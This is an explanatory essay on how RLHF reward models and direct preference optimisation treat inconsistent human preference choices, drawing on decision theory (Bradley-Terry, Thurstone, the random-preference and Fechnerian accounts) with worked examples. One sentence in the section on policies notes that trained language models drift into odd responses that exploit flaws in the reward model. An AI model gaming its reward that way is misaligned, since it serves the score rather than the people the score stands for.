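# What reward models estimate when human choices are inconsistent

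## Inconsistent choices and how reward models are trained on them

People offered the same two options twice often choose differently the second time. Economists and psychologists have recorded such reversals in laboratory experiments since the early 1950s, mostly with gambles for small sums of money. They explain these reversals in three main ways: people misjudge what the options are worth to them, they make a mistake in carrying out their choice, or they want different things at different times.

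The question now matters in practice because AI developers train language models on human choices of the same form. An *annotator*, a person who compares or rates outputs to produce training data, sees two responses to a question and picks the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model* to many of these choices. It gives each response a single score, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. What the score measures depends on why annotators contradict themselves.

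### How often people change their answers

The *reversal rate* is the share of repeated comparisons in which a person changes their answer. Economists commonly put it at 15 to 30 per cent for choices repeated within a short time. *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) cites seven studies from 1951 to 1998 for that range. In the most recent, 92 people chose twice between the gambles in each of 40 pairs, none of which had an obviously better option, and changed 676 of 3,680 answers (18.4 per cent).

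Reversal rates in newer work are similar or somewhat lower. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024), 155 people chose four times between the gambles in each of 47 pairs. Two answers by the same person to the same pair agreed 80.7 per cent of the time, a reversal rate of about 19 per cent. The researchers had already dropped eleven participants who did not reliably pick the plainly better gamble in a few check questions, so gross inattention is a poor explanation for the reversals. Repeating the questions in the same order, instead of shuffling them as experimenters usually do, made no difference.

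In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025), 103 students faced 37 pairs of gambles four times each, and in 18.79 per cent of cases a student's four answers to a pair were not all the same. This figure has to be converted before it can be compared with the other numbers, which are reversal rates. When a student answers three times one way and once the other, three of the six possible pairings of her answers disagree, and with a two-two split four of the six do. The implied reversal rate is therefore between 9 and 13 per cent. The usual range is a rough guide, and the rate depends heavily on which pairs the experimenter picks, since both teams found that people contradict themselves more when the two options are close in value. Annotators of AI responses also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), returning participants preferred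 the same response in only 68.0 per cent of 75 repeated comparisons.

### From a comparison to a score

Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts from a language model that already follows instructions. One or more models write two responses to a prompt, and an annotator compares them, often on a graded scale that runs from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes scales of five and eight points and notes that several projects reduced the grades to a choice of one response over the other before training.

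Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The training record consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. It does not record how strongly the annotator felt, who the annotator was, or which response the same person would have chosen the next day. AI models now also supply many such labels. Lambert reports that these labels perform comparably to human ones in academic work, while leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

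The reward model itself is usually a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. To connect these numbers to choices, developers need a formula for the *choice probability*, the chance that an annotator picks one response over another in a given comparison. Nearly all of them use the *Bradley-Terry model*:

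P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In other words, the *log-odds* of choosing A over B, the natural logarithm of p divided by 1 − p, equal A's score minus B's. Where this formula comes from is a separate matter; for training, it is enough that it turns any pair of scores into a probability. Training then adjusts the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

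−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss for a comparison is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Contradictory answers therefore pull the scores towards a compromise. Suppose annotators choose A over B 70 per cent of the time. For this pair alone, the average loss is lowest when σ of the score gap equals 0.7, which happens at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If they had chosen A every time, widening the gap would always have lowered the loss further, so no finite gap would have been best. The size of the gap therefore comes from the inconsistency in the data, though in a real reward model it also depends on what the model has learned from similar pairs. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt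 leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### From a score to a policy

With the scores in hand, developers return to the language model, which researchers in this field call the *policy* and write as π(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x. Pushing the policy towards the highest score without restraint tends to go wrong, because the policy drifts into odd responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood before this stage. For each prompt they maximise

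(average of r(x, y) over responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π/π_ref), which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The number β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference.

This problem has an exact solution, and Lambert derives it in full. Define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

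where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). Practical training algorithms only approximate it.

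For two responses, the odds of A against B under the new policy are the odds under the reference policy multiplied by exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B))/β). With the reward gap of 0.85 and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, the trained policy produces A 70 per cent of the time at β = 1, which matches the annotators' own split. The share rises to about 84 per cent at β = 0.5 and 99.98 per cent at β = 0.1. The trained policy therefore depends on the size of the gap as well as its sign, and the size came from the annotators' inconsistency. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that does without a separate reward model, relies on the same assumption about how people choose, because it substitutes the formula for π* into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the comparisons.

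### Three places where chance can enter

In 2002 the economists Graham Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Robert Sugden divided a decision into three stages: a person selects a preference to apply, calculates the values of the options under that preference, and acts on the result. Chance might affect any of these stages, and each possibility gives a different explanation of why a person's answers change.

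An annotator might compare two answers to a question about repaying a mortgage early. The concise answer, C, is two sentences long, and the thorough answer, T, goes through the exceptions. Over many separate occasions, the annotator picks T 70 per cent of the time. The annotator is assumed to place unobserved values on the two answers, called their *latent utilities* and written u(T) and u(C).

The *random-preference account* puts chance at the moment of selecting a preference:

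choose T if u_s(T) > u_s(C), where s is a state of mind that varies at random from one occasion to the next and u_s is the utility function that goes with it.

Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed this idea in 1963. Loomes and colleagues, describing it for gambles, say that a person feels bolder at some moments and more cautious at others, and has slightly different preferences in each mood. On this account, the annotator cares most about completeness seven times out of ten and about the reader's time the other three, and every answer correctly reports the annotator's preference at that moment.

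Under the *Fechnerian account*, named after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, the preference stays fixed and chance enters the calculation:

choose T if u(T) − u(C) + ε > 0, where ε is a random error with an average of zero, new at each comparison.

The typical size of ε, in units of utility, is the *noise scale*. In this model, the annotator always values the thorough answer more, but 30 per cent of the time misjudges the pair badly enough to pick the concise one by mistake. The frequency of these errors also indicates how much better the thorough answer is. If ε follows a normal distribution, a 70/30 split means that the true difference in utility is about half the standard deviation of ε. Loomes and colleagues note that most researchers who study risky choice use some version of this model.

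That leaves the last stage, action. On the *trembling-hand account* the annotator has a fixed preference and judges it correctly, but does not always carry it out:

with probability 1 − τ choose whichever of T and C has the higher utility u; with probability τ choose between them at random, with equal chances.

The random choice is called a *tremble*, and its probability, τ, is the same for every pair. A tremble picks each answer half the time, so a 30 per cent share for the concise answer requires τ = 0.6. The annotator would then be answering at random most of the time, for every pair. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden thought trembles were uncommon and useful mainly as an addition to one of the other accounts. *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model* (Conte and Hey, 2018) uses them this way, adding a tremble to both a fixed-preference model and a random-preference model estimated on the same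 data.

A reward model fitted to this annotator's answers scores the thorough response about 0.85 higher than the concise one, whichever account is true. A policy trained at β = 0.1 then almost never writes the concise response. If the concise choices were misjudgements or slips, the policy serves the annotator well. If they expressed what the annotator wanted at the time, the policy gives the wrong response three times in ten.

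Some economists have proposed another explanation, that people vary their answers on purpose because they like to mix. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this by letting participants choose the mixture they wanted, in steps of a quarter, and comparing it with the proportions in their four repeated choices. The two did not match. When offered a coin toss that cost money, participants took it 4.5 per cent of the time, and 165 of 221 never did. Some people do randomise when the option is free and explicitly offered, but this seems unlikely to explain much of the inconsistency in ordinary repeated choices.

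### One person's variation and disagreement between people

All three accounts concern a single person who answers the same question more than once. Training data usually come from many people, who also disagree with one another. *Pooled data*, comparisons from many annotators analysed as if one person had made them, mix each person's inconsistency with disagreement between people.

Suppose two groups of ten annotators each compare the mortgage answers many times. In the first group, seven annotators always choose the thorough answer and three always choose the concise one. In the second, all ten choose the thorough answer with probability 0.7, independently each time. Both groups produce a 70/30 split in the pooled data and the same score gap of 0.85. But nobody in the first group ever changes their choice, while each annotator in the second chooses differently on two occasions with probability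 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. (This is higher than the laboratory rates because experiments average over many pairs, including easy ones.) Real responses are not quite independent. Spicer and colleagues found that two responses agreed less often the further apart they came in the session.

The training objective pools annotators by summing the loss on every triple, regardless of who supplied it. If each comparison comes from a different annotator picked at random, the random-preference rule describes the data exactly, even when every annotator has a single fixed preference, because s then stands for a person instead of a mood. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024), for example, explicitly adopts this reading. It splits utility into a public part that everyone shares and a private part, labelled noise, that is unique to each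 person. An annotator's firm opinion therefore counts as noise around the public's view. Lambert lists as an open question whether to treat such disagreement as noise or as signal.

Confusion also arises because researchers use "random utility" in different senses. Conte and Hey reserve it for fixed preferences with an added error, and use "random preference" for varying tastes that people apply without error. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also use "random utility" for the added error. Many decision theorists apply the term to any probability distribution over utility functions, including one that represents varying tastes, and the 2024 paper on AI training uses it for differences between people. The notation adds to the confusion because u(T) plus a random term looks the same whether the random term stands for a misjudgement, a passing mood or another person's opinion.

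## What the Bradley-Terry formula assumes

Researchers usually justify the Bradley-Terry formula with a version of the Fechnerian account in which the errors have a particular distribution. The formula follows exactly from these assumptions, but it also follows from quite different ones, including some under which nobody makes an error.

### From random errors to the formula

The standard version, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives it, takes the latent utility of response y on one occasion to be

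U(y) = r(y) + ε_y,

where r(y) is a fixed score and the errors ε_y are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. This is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, and statisticians mostly use it for extremes such as the highest flood of the year. A standard Gumbel error is below any given number t with probability exp(−e^(−t)).

The annotator chooses A over B if U(A) is greater than U(B). Write d for the score gap r(A) − r(B), and suppose the error on A turns out to be t. The annotator then chooses A if the error on B is below t + d, which happens with probability exp(−e^(−(t + d))). Averaging over all values of t, each weighted by the Gumbel density e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)), gives

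P(A chosen over B) = ∫ e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t) · (1 + e^(−d))) dt.

Substituting w = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−w · (1 + e^(−d))) for w from zero to infinity. The integral equals 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which is σ(d), the Bradley-Terry formula.

The difference between two independent standard Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution, which is symmetrical and has slightly heavier tails than the normal. An annotator comparing the thorough mortgage answer, T, with the concise one, C, therefore follows the Fechnerian rule, with r as the utility and a logistic error ε whose standard deviation is about 1.81.

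The formula assumes that the standard deviation of annotators' errors is the same for every pair. Their errors would then be as large, on average, when they compare two one-line answers about a capital city as when they compare two long answers about inheritance tax. Some newer reward models drop this assumption. For example, the model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* estimates a separate spread for each response and assumes normally distributed errors.

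Normal errors were also the choice of the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published his law of comparative judgment in 1927. Thurstone's general model lets every item have its own spread. In the simplest version, known as Case V, the errors are independent and all have the same standard deviation s, so that

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. For moderate splits this is hard to tell from Bradley-Terry. If annotators choose A 70 per cent of the time, the implied difference in utility is 0.52 standard deviations of ε with normal errors and 0.47 with logistic ones. The two models diverge for lopsided pairs. When annotators choose A 999 times in 1,000, the implied differences are 3.1 and 3.8 standard deviations. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, put the popularity of the logistic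 curve down to a better empirical fit and mathematical convenience, citing work on rating chess players.

Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that error distributions other than the Gumbel also lead to the Bradley-Terry formula when people choose between two options at a time. Pairwise data can reveal at most the distribution of the difference between two errors, so only choices from three or more options single out the Gumbel.

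### Where the formula came from

Thurstone had errors of judgement in mind, unlike several others who arrived at the formula. He asked people to compare weights, samples of handwriting and, later, statements about capital punishment, and he assumed that the same item makes a slightly different impression each time a person considers it.

In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed a way to rate chess players who had not all played one another. Each player has a strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strengths are e^(r(A)) and e^(r(B)), this chance equals σ(r(A) − r(B)). The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at the same model in 1952, as a general method for analysing paired comparisons. In a chess tournament the randomness comes from the games, and no judge has to estimate anything.

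R. Duncan Luce, another psychologist, derived the formula in 1959 from a condition on choice probabilities. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states this condition, Luce's *choice axiom*, in terms of a large menu and a smaller menu drawn from it. The probability of choosing an option from the large menu must equal the probability that the choice from the large menu is one of the options in the smaller menu, multiplied by the probability of choosing that option when only the smaller menu is offered. Equivalently, the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If every option also has some chance of being picked from any pair, each has a score r such that people choose it with probability proportional to e^r. For two options, that is the Bradley-Terry formula. Luce's axiom does not involve utilities or errors, but Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley later found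 that independent Gumbel errors produce the same probabilities, which connected Luce's model to Thurstone's.

The economist Daniel McFadden traced chance to another source, differences in taste across a population. Recalling the mid-1960s in ACCESS Magazine, McFadden explained that when tastes differ, self-interest leads some people to one option and others to another. The costs and other attributes of the options determine where in the distribution of tastes people switch. McFadden drew on the work of Thurstone, Luce and Jacob Marschak to turn this idea into a practical statistical method, now known as the logit model. In a Nobel lecture, McFadden (2000) contrasted this approach with older consumer theory, which had treated departures from its predictions as data errors and ignored unobserved factors within and between people. In this economic tradition, the random term covers everything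 the researcher cannot see, including real differences in what people want.

In 2017, AI researchers adopted the formula for learning from human comparisons. Sun and colleagues observe that the papers that established the method between then and 2022 did not explain how randomness arises in human annotations or what must be true of annotators for the model to apply. By then the formula had at least four interpretations, and the training procedure is the same whichever is right.

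### What training matches

Suppose a share p of annotators choose A over B. The average training loss for this pair is

−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(d)),

which statisticians call the cross-entropy between the observed split and the predicted one. Training can match a single pair exactly, as it did with the 70/30 split. With three or more responses each score affects several pairs at once, and there may be no set of scores that gets every pair right.

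The calculation is easiest if every response has its own freely adjustable score and all pairs occur equally often. When r(A) increases slightly, the loss for the pair A and B changes at the rate σ(r(A) − r(B)) − p(A, B), where p(A, B) is the observed share choosing A. At the minimum these changes must cancel out over all the responses that A met, so that

average over B of σ(r(A) − r(B)) = average over B of p(A, B).

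The *first-order condition* of the loss is that the fitted model gives each response the same average win rate as it had in the data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace the identity back to Zermelo. They show that the fitted scores so rank responses by their average win rates, which voting theorists call Borda counts.

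A Bradley-Terry fit can match each answer's average win rate and still get every pair wrong. Suppose there is a third mortgage answer, L, which only links to the lender's terms. An annotator ranks the answers T, C, L and picks the better one 70 per cent of the time, whichever two are shown, as a trembling-hand annotator with τ = 0.6 would. Bradley-Terry cannot reproduce this pattern. A 70 per cent win rate requires a gap of about 0.85, and gaps of that size from T to C and from C to L would make T beat L about 84 per cent of the time. The best fit instead has gaps of about 0.58, which predict 64 per cent for T against C, 64 per cent for C against L and 76 per cent for T against L. The average win rate for T is still 70 per cent, as it should be.

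*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the systems behind most image generators, describes reward training as adjusting the model's win probabilities until they match the human win rates in the data. This description is accurate for individual pairs only if human choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

Real training data also contain far fewer comparisons per response than this calculation assumes. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot arena, where people had made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. Its observed win rate is then either zero or one, and a freely adjustable score would go to negative or positive infinity. Reward models avoid this because they are neural networks that give similar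 scores to similar responses. They learn moderate gaps mostly because annotators answered in opposite ways about different pairs that the network represents similarly. The assumption of a single noise scale therefore has to hold across thousands of prompts, since there are seldom enough answers about any one pair to check it there.

### What the scores leave undetermined

Econometricians routinely ask whether models other than the true one could have produced the same data. They call this problem *identification*. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes it as the defining challenge of econometrics, whereas reinforcement learning researchers have mostly worked with simulators and worried about computation. Reward learning has an identification problem even if the Fechnerian account is entirely correct.

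Let u be the annotator's latent utility and let the Gumbel errors have scale τ instead of 1. (This τ measures the size of an error and has nothing to do with the probability of a tremble.) The choice probability becomes

P(A chosen over B) = σ((u(A) − u(B)) / τ).

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) starts from this version and sets τ to 1 for simplicity. This doesn't affect predictions of choices, because no set of comparisons could reveal τ separately from the scale of the rewards. For example, an annotator who values A two units more than B and makes errors of scale 2 chooses A 73 per cent of the time, as does one who values A one unit more and makes errors of scale 1.

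The fitted score therefore estimates u/τ plus an unknown constant. A gap of 0.85 means the difference in utility is 0.85 times the scale of the errors. That gap could come from careful annotators who slightly prefer the thorough answer or from careless ones who strongly prefer it. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt. So a score of 3 for a tax answer and 1 for a poem does not show that the tax answer is better, or even that annotators would think so.

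The missing scale affects the trained policy. Under this account, the factor exp(r/β) in the policy's formula equals exp(u/(τβ)), apart from a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Doubling the size of the annotators' errors therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty β. Training with a penalty uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Only the order matters in systems that generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score, so for those systems Sun and colleagues are right that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, and that Bradley-Terry is therefore one option among several.

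Direct preference optimisation can do without a separate reward model only because the level of the scores does not matter. Solving the formula for the best policy, π*, for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term is very hard to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another. With π as the policy in training, the choice probability becomes

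P(A chosen over B) = σ(β · log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β · log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x))).

Developers minimise the same cross-entropy loss, with this expression in place of the reward gap. The method still requires the log-odds of human choices to equal the difference between two numbers, one for each response. Dong and colleagues show that their results on preferences no single score can represent also apply to this method.

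### The same probabilities without errors

Now suppose that 1,000 annotators each have a fixed ranking of the three mortgage answers and always choose accordingly. They are divided as follows.

| Ranking, best first | Share of annotators |
|---|---|
| T, C, L | 43.4% |
| T, L, C | 18.6% |
| C, T, L | 22.5% |
| C, L, T | 4.1% |
| L, T, C | 8.0% |
| L, C, T | 3.4% |

Adding up the rows shows that 70 per cent of the annotators prefer T to C, 70 per cent prefer C to L, and 84.5 per cent prefer T to L. These are the Bradley-Terry probabilities for score gaps of 0.85, 0.85 and 1.69. With enough comparisons, a reward model would fit these percentages perfectly, even though no annotator ever makes a mistake.

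The shares are calculated by filling the places in order. Each answer has a weight proportional to e^r, here 49 for T, 21 for C and 9 for L. An answer is drawn for first place with probability proportional to its weight, and second place is filled in the same way from the remaining two. T comes first with probability 49/79, and C then comes second with probability 21/30, which gives 43.4 per cent for the first row. Statisticians call the result a Plackett-Luce distribution. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) shows that filling the places one at a time leads to this distribution under any choice rule that satisfies Luce's axiom, and *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) starts from the same construction to build more flexible models.

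The recipe works for any number of responses and any scores. The general result goes back to Block and Marschak (1959), who showed in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* that a population of people with fixed rankings can always reproduce the probabilities of Luce's model. Four years later, Marschak helped formulate the random-preference account.

The Gumbel derivation helps to explain why, because it requires only that U(A) exceed U(B) with the right probability in a single comparison. If each person draws the terms ε_T, ε_C and ε_L once and keeps them for life, each sum r + ε is that person's actual utility rather than a distorted impression of a value, and sorting the three sums gives that person's ranking. Saito (2019) proves in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models* that, in general, a distribution over utility functions can generate a set of choice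 probabilities if and only if a distribution over rankings can.

Repeating a question would identify annotators with fixed rankings, but not annotators whose rankings change with their mood. An annotator who draws a new ranking from the table before every comparison chooses T over C, and reverses that choice, exactly as often as a Fechnerian annotator with the same scores. Even if the Bradley-Terry formula fits the pairwise data well and matches the reversal rate, this is therefore only weak evidence that annotators are making errors about a stable preference.

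### Scores for data that do not fit

Many other populations do not satisfy the formula. Suppose the annotators instead form three equal groups, with the rankings T, C, L in the first, C, L, T in the second and L, T, C in the third. Each annotator is consistent, but two thirds prefer T to C, two thirds prefer C to L, and two thirds prefer L to T.

Dong and colleagues use these proportions to show that no scores can fit. Each comparison has log-odds of ln 2, about 0.69, so the log-odds around the circle add up to 2.08, but differences between scores around a circle always add up to zero. Training still returns three equal scores. The fitted model predicts an even split for every pair and has an average loss of 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model with the true probabilities. A developer who looked only at the scores and the loss would see the same numbers if annotators had no preference among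 the three answers.

The formula can also fail for a group even when it holds for each member. Dong and colleagues give every annotator a personal set of utilities, add Gumbel errors to each comparison, and average the resulting probabilities over annotators. Suppose that for half the annotators, T's utility exceeds C's by 2 and C's exceeds L's by 2, while the other half are indifferent and choose at random. In the pooled data, annotators choose T over C 69 per cent of the time, and C over L equally often. If Bradley-Terry held for the pool, they would choose T over L 83 per cent of the time, but they do so only 74 per cent of the time. This happens because the average of several logistic curves is not generally a logistic curve.

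### Assuming the equation and assuming the psychology

People use the name Bradley-Terry for two different assumptions. The first is that each response can be given a score so that the difference between any two scores equals the log-odds of choosing one response over the other. This implies, for instance, that the log-odds of T over C and of C over L add up to those of T over L. Because it concerns only choice probabilities, enough data could refute it without anybody knowing what annotators were thinking. The second is that annotators have stable utilities and judge them with errors of a certain kind. This psychological assumption implies the first, but the first could be true even if annotators judged in some other way.

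Recent papers differ in which of these they adopt. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) assumes only that some reward function satisfies the equation. Halpern and colleagues likewise call the model correctly specified when the equation holds, with p(A, B) as the probability that a randomly selected annotator prefers A. They object to the usual description of reward learning as estimating hidden utilities from noisy comparisons, because it makes reconciling conflicting opinions look like a technical detail. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats each response's score as random and recovers Bradley-Terry as the special case in which the difference between two scores follows a logistic distribution with a scale of one. The derivation is the same whether the randomness comes from error or from differences in taste.

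The version in Sun and colleagues is harder to classify. Each response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and compares the two totals without further error. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. An individual annotator would always answer the same question the same way, so the annotators behave like people with fixed, differing preferences. Only the word "bias" implies that they are mistaken. Sun and colleagues add that one could derive the same formula by putting the randomness in the comparison instead of the scores.

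Confusing the two assumptions leads to two opposite mistakes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* lists differences between annotators among the ways in which real data violate its assumption. Such differences do contradict the psychological assumption that annotators share one utility, but they need not contradict the equation, as the population with six rankings shows. The opposite mistake is to take a well-fitting reward model as evidence that a shared utility exists.

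A developer who wants to predict how the next annotator from the same pool will choose needs only the Bradley-Terry equation. To treat the higher-scoring response as better for everybody, the developer also has to assume that the psychological account behind the equation is correct.

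## When annotators misjudge value: the Fechnerian account

If the Fechnerian account is true, the gap between two fitted scores estimates the difference in utility divided by the noise scale. If the noise scale is the same for every comparison, the developer can compensate for it by changing the penalty β. But annotators probably make larger errors on some prompts than on others, because some answers are much harder to judge.

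### Hard questions look unimportant

Annotators compare a good and a bad answer to each of two prompts, one about how much notice a tenant must give and the other about how a divorcing couple should divide a pension. In both cases, the good answer is worth 2 units more to them. They can check a notice period in seconds, so the noise scale for that prompt is 1. The mistake in the bad pension answer is hard to spot, so the noise scale for that prompt is 4.

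| | Notice period | Pension |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in utility | 2 | 2 |
| Noise scale | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of choosing the good answer | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Fitted score gap | 2 | 0.5 |
| Factor by which training multiplies the odds of the good answer (β = 1) | 7.4 | 1.65 |

If the reference policy gives good and bad answers equally often, the trained policy gives the bad answer to 12 per cent of the tenants and 38 per cent of the couples. With the true utilities as rewards, the figure would be 12 per cent for both. The annotators cared just as much about the pension, but they often failed to see which answer was better, and the reward model cannot distinguish this from not caring.

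The reverse also happens. If one answer misspells a name, the difference might be worth only 0.5, but annotators notice it so reliably that the noise scale is 0.25. The fitted gap is then 2, the same as for the wrong notice period.

Changing β does not help, because it affects every prompt at once. At β = 0.25 the factor for the pension question rises to the correct 7.4, but the factor for the notice period rises to almost 3,000.

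As long as all comparisons for a prompt share one noise scale, the scores still rank the responses to that prompt correctly. The ranking can be wrong if some responses are harder to judge than others. Suppose the three mortgage answers have utilities of 3 for the thorough answer (T), 2 for the concise one (C) and 0 for the link (L). The noise scale is 4 in any comparison that involves T, which is long and technical, and 1 when annotators compare C with L. Annotators then choose T over C 56 per cent of the time, T over L 68 per cent and C over L 88 per cent. T beats both others, but its average win rate is only 62 per cent, against 66 per cent for C. If all three pairs are equally common, Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by average win rate, and the fit puts C about 0.1 above T. Even a system that only keeps the highest-scoring response would therefore pick C, although T has the higher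 utility.

### Letting the noise scale vary

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) starts from a heteroskedastic Bradley-Terry model, meaning one in which the size of the errors varies. The noise scale, q(x), depends on the prompt x, so the chance of choosing A over B is σ(Δ/q(x)), where Δ is A's reward minus B's.

A developer who knew q(x) could easily correct the error by dividing the reward difference by q(x) inside the training loss. The pension question would then get the correct fitted gap, 4 × 0.5 = 2. But the developer can estimate only the standardised gap from choices. This is the difference in reward divided by the noise scale, which is unknown and can now differ between prompts. However many annotators answer, a 62 per cent split is equally consistent with a gap of 2 and a noise scale of 4, or a gap of 0.5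 and a noise scale of 1.

Khorasani and colleagues therefore bring in a second kind of information. In the public datasets they use, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, annotators also graded the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. The method turns each grade into a margin m, by which the reward gap ought to exceed zero, and replaces the gap in the usual loss with one of two expressions:

gap / q(x) − m, or (gap − m) / q(x).

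With the first, the policy has to produce a larger gap on noisier prompts, because the gap must reach m · q(x) before the expression turns positive. With the second, the target is m whatever the noise, and a large q(x) only weakens the pull towards it. The choice between them depends on whether annotators use "much better" to mean a large difference in value or a difference that is large compared with their uncertainty, which cannot be determined from the datasets.

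To estimate the noise scale q(x), the researchers split the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies, each on four of the groups. For each comparison, they measure the reward gap using the policy that was not trained on its prompt. A small neural network learns to predict q(x) from features of the prompt. The loss pushes q(x) up when the measured gap is below the margin and down when it is above. The network's output stays between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 across prompts, so the fourfold difference between the notice period and the pension is the largest it can represent. They then freeze the network and train the final policy.

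The result depends on how well an auxiliary policy reproduces the annotators' grades, which is only loosely related to how much the annotators erred. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge this and prove that the fitted scale can differ between two prompts just because response lengths vary more for one of them. They add a version of the method that divides by length to remove this effect.

They also work out when known margins would determine the noise scale, q. Suppose annotators compare A with B, B with C and A with C, and each comparison has a margin, m, of 1. The true gaps satisfy gap(A, B) + gap(B, C) = gap(A, C). Adding the values of (gap − m)/q for the first two pairs and subtracting the value for the third therefore cancels the gaps and leaves −1/q, which gives q. With margins of 1, 1 and 2, the margins cancel too, and q could be anything. In general, the margins determine q only if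 they cannot be written as differences between fixed numbers attached to the responses. Excluding records that compare a response with itself, only 12 of the 22,756 training prompts from HelpSteer3 meet this condition, and none of the 6,765 from HelpSteer2 do. Nearly all the prompts have a single pair of responses. Even for the 12, finding q requires knowing the values of (gap − m)/q, which annotators do not report.

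The grades do contain some information about reliability. In one check on HelpSteer3, the researchers set aside one annotator's vote at a time and kept the cases in which all the other annotators of that pair agreed on the better response. The remaining annotator agreed with them 96.4 per cent of the time when their average preference was weak, and always when it was stronger. But either larger differences in utility or smaller errors would produce this pattern. An annotator who misjudges the pension answers will presumably misjudge the strength of the preference too.

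The method seems to work as a training technique. On 800 test prompts, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with the length-adjusted version, beat a model trained by ordinary direct preference optimisation 65.3 per cent of the time. With q(x) fixed at 1 for every prompt, the figure fell to 56.6 per cent, so the learned scales account for much of the improvement. The judge in this test was a reward model. If its scores also conflated difficulty with unimportance, they could not show whether the method had corrected that error. The learned scales also did better in a separate test judged by GPT-4.1, by 21.6 to 17.8 per cent in wins against a common set of reference answers. These improvements are only weak evidence that the fitted scales measure annotators' errors.

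### When the errors are not logistic

The Fechnerian account does not require logistic errors. Ryan (2017), in *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness*, uses a broader definition common in decision theory, with a utility function u and a function F such that

P(A chosen over B) = F(u(A) − u(B)).

F must never decrease, and F(d) + F(−d) must equal 1. Econometricians call F the *link function*. Bradley-Terry is the case where F is σ. In general, F may be flat around zero. Annotators then choose evenly between two responses whose utilities differ slightly, and no number of comparisons of that pair would reveal the difference.

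Using the wrong link function distorts the sizes of the fitted gaps. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, runs simulations with the link

F(d) = ½ σ(4(d − s)) + ½ σ(4(d + s)),

which is logistic when s = 0. At s = 1.5 it is nearly flat in the middle, as it might be for annotators who overlook small differences. A gap of 1 then produces a 56 per cent split, and a gap of 2 produces a 94 per cent split. The log-odds are 0.24 and 2.76, so a developer who assumes Bradley-Terry would conclude that the second difference is more than eleven times as large as the first, when it is only twice as large.

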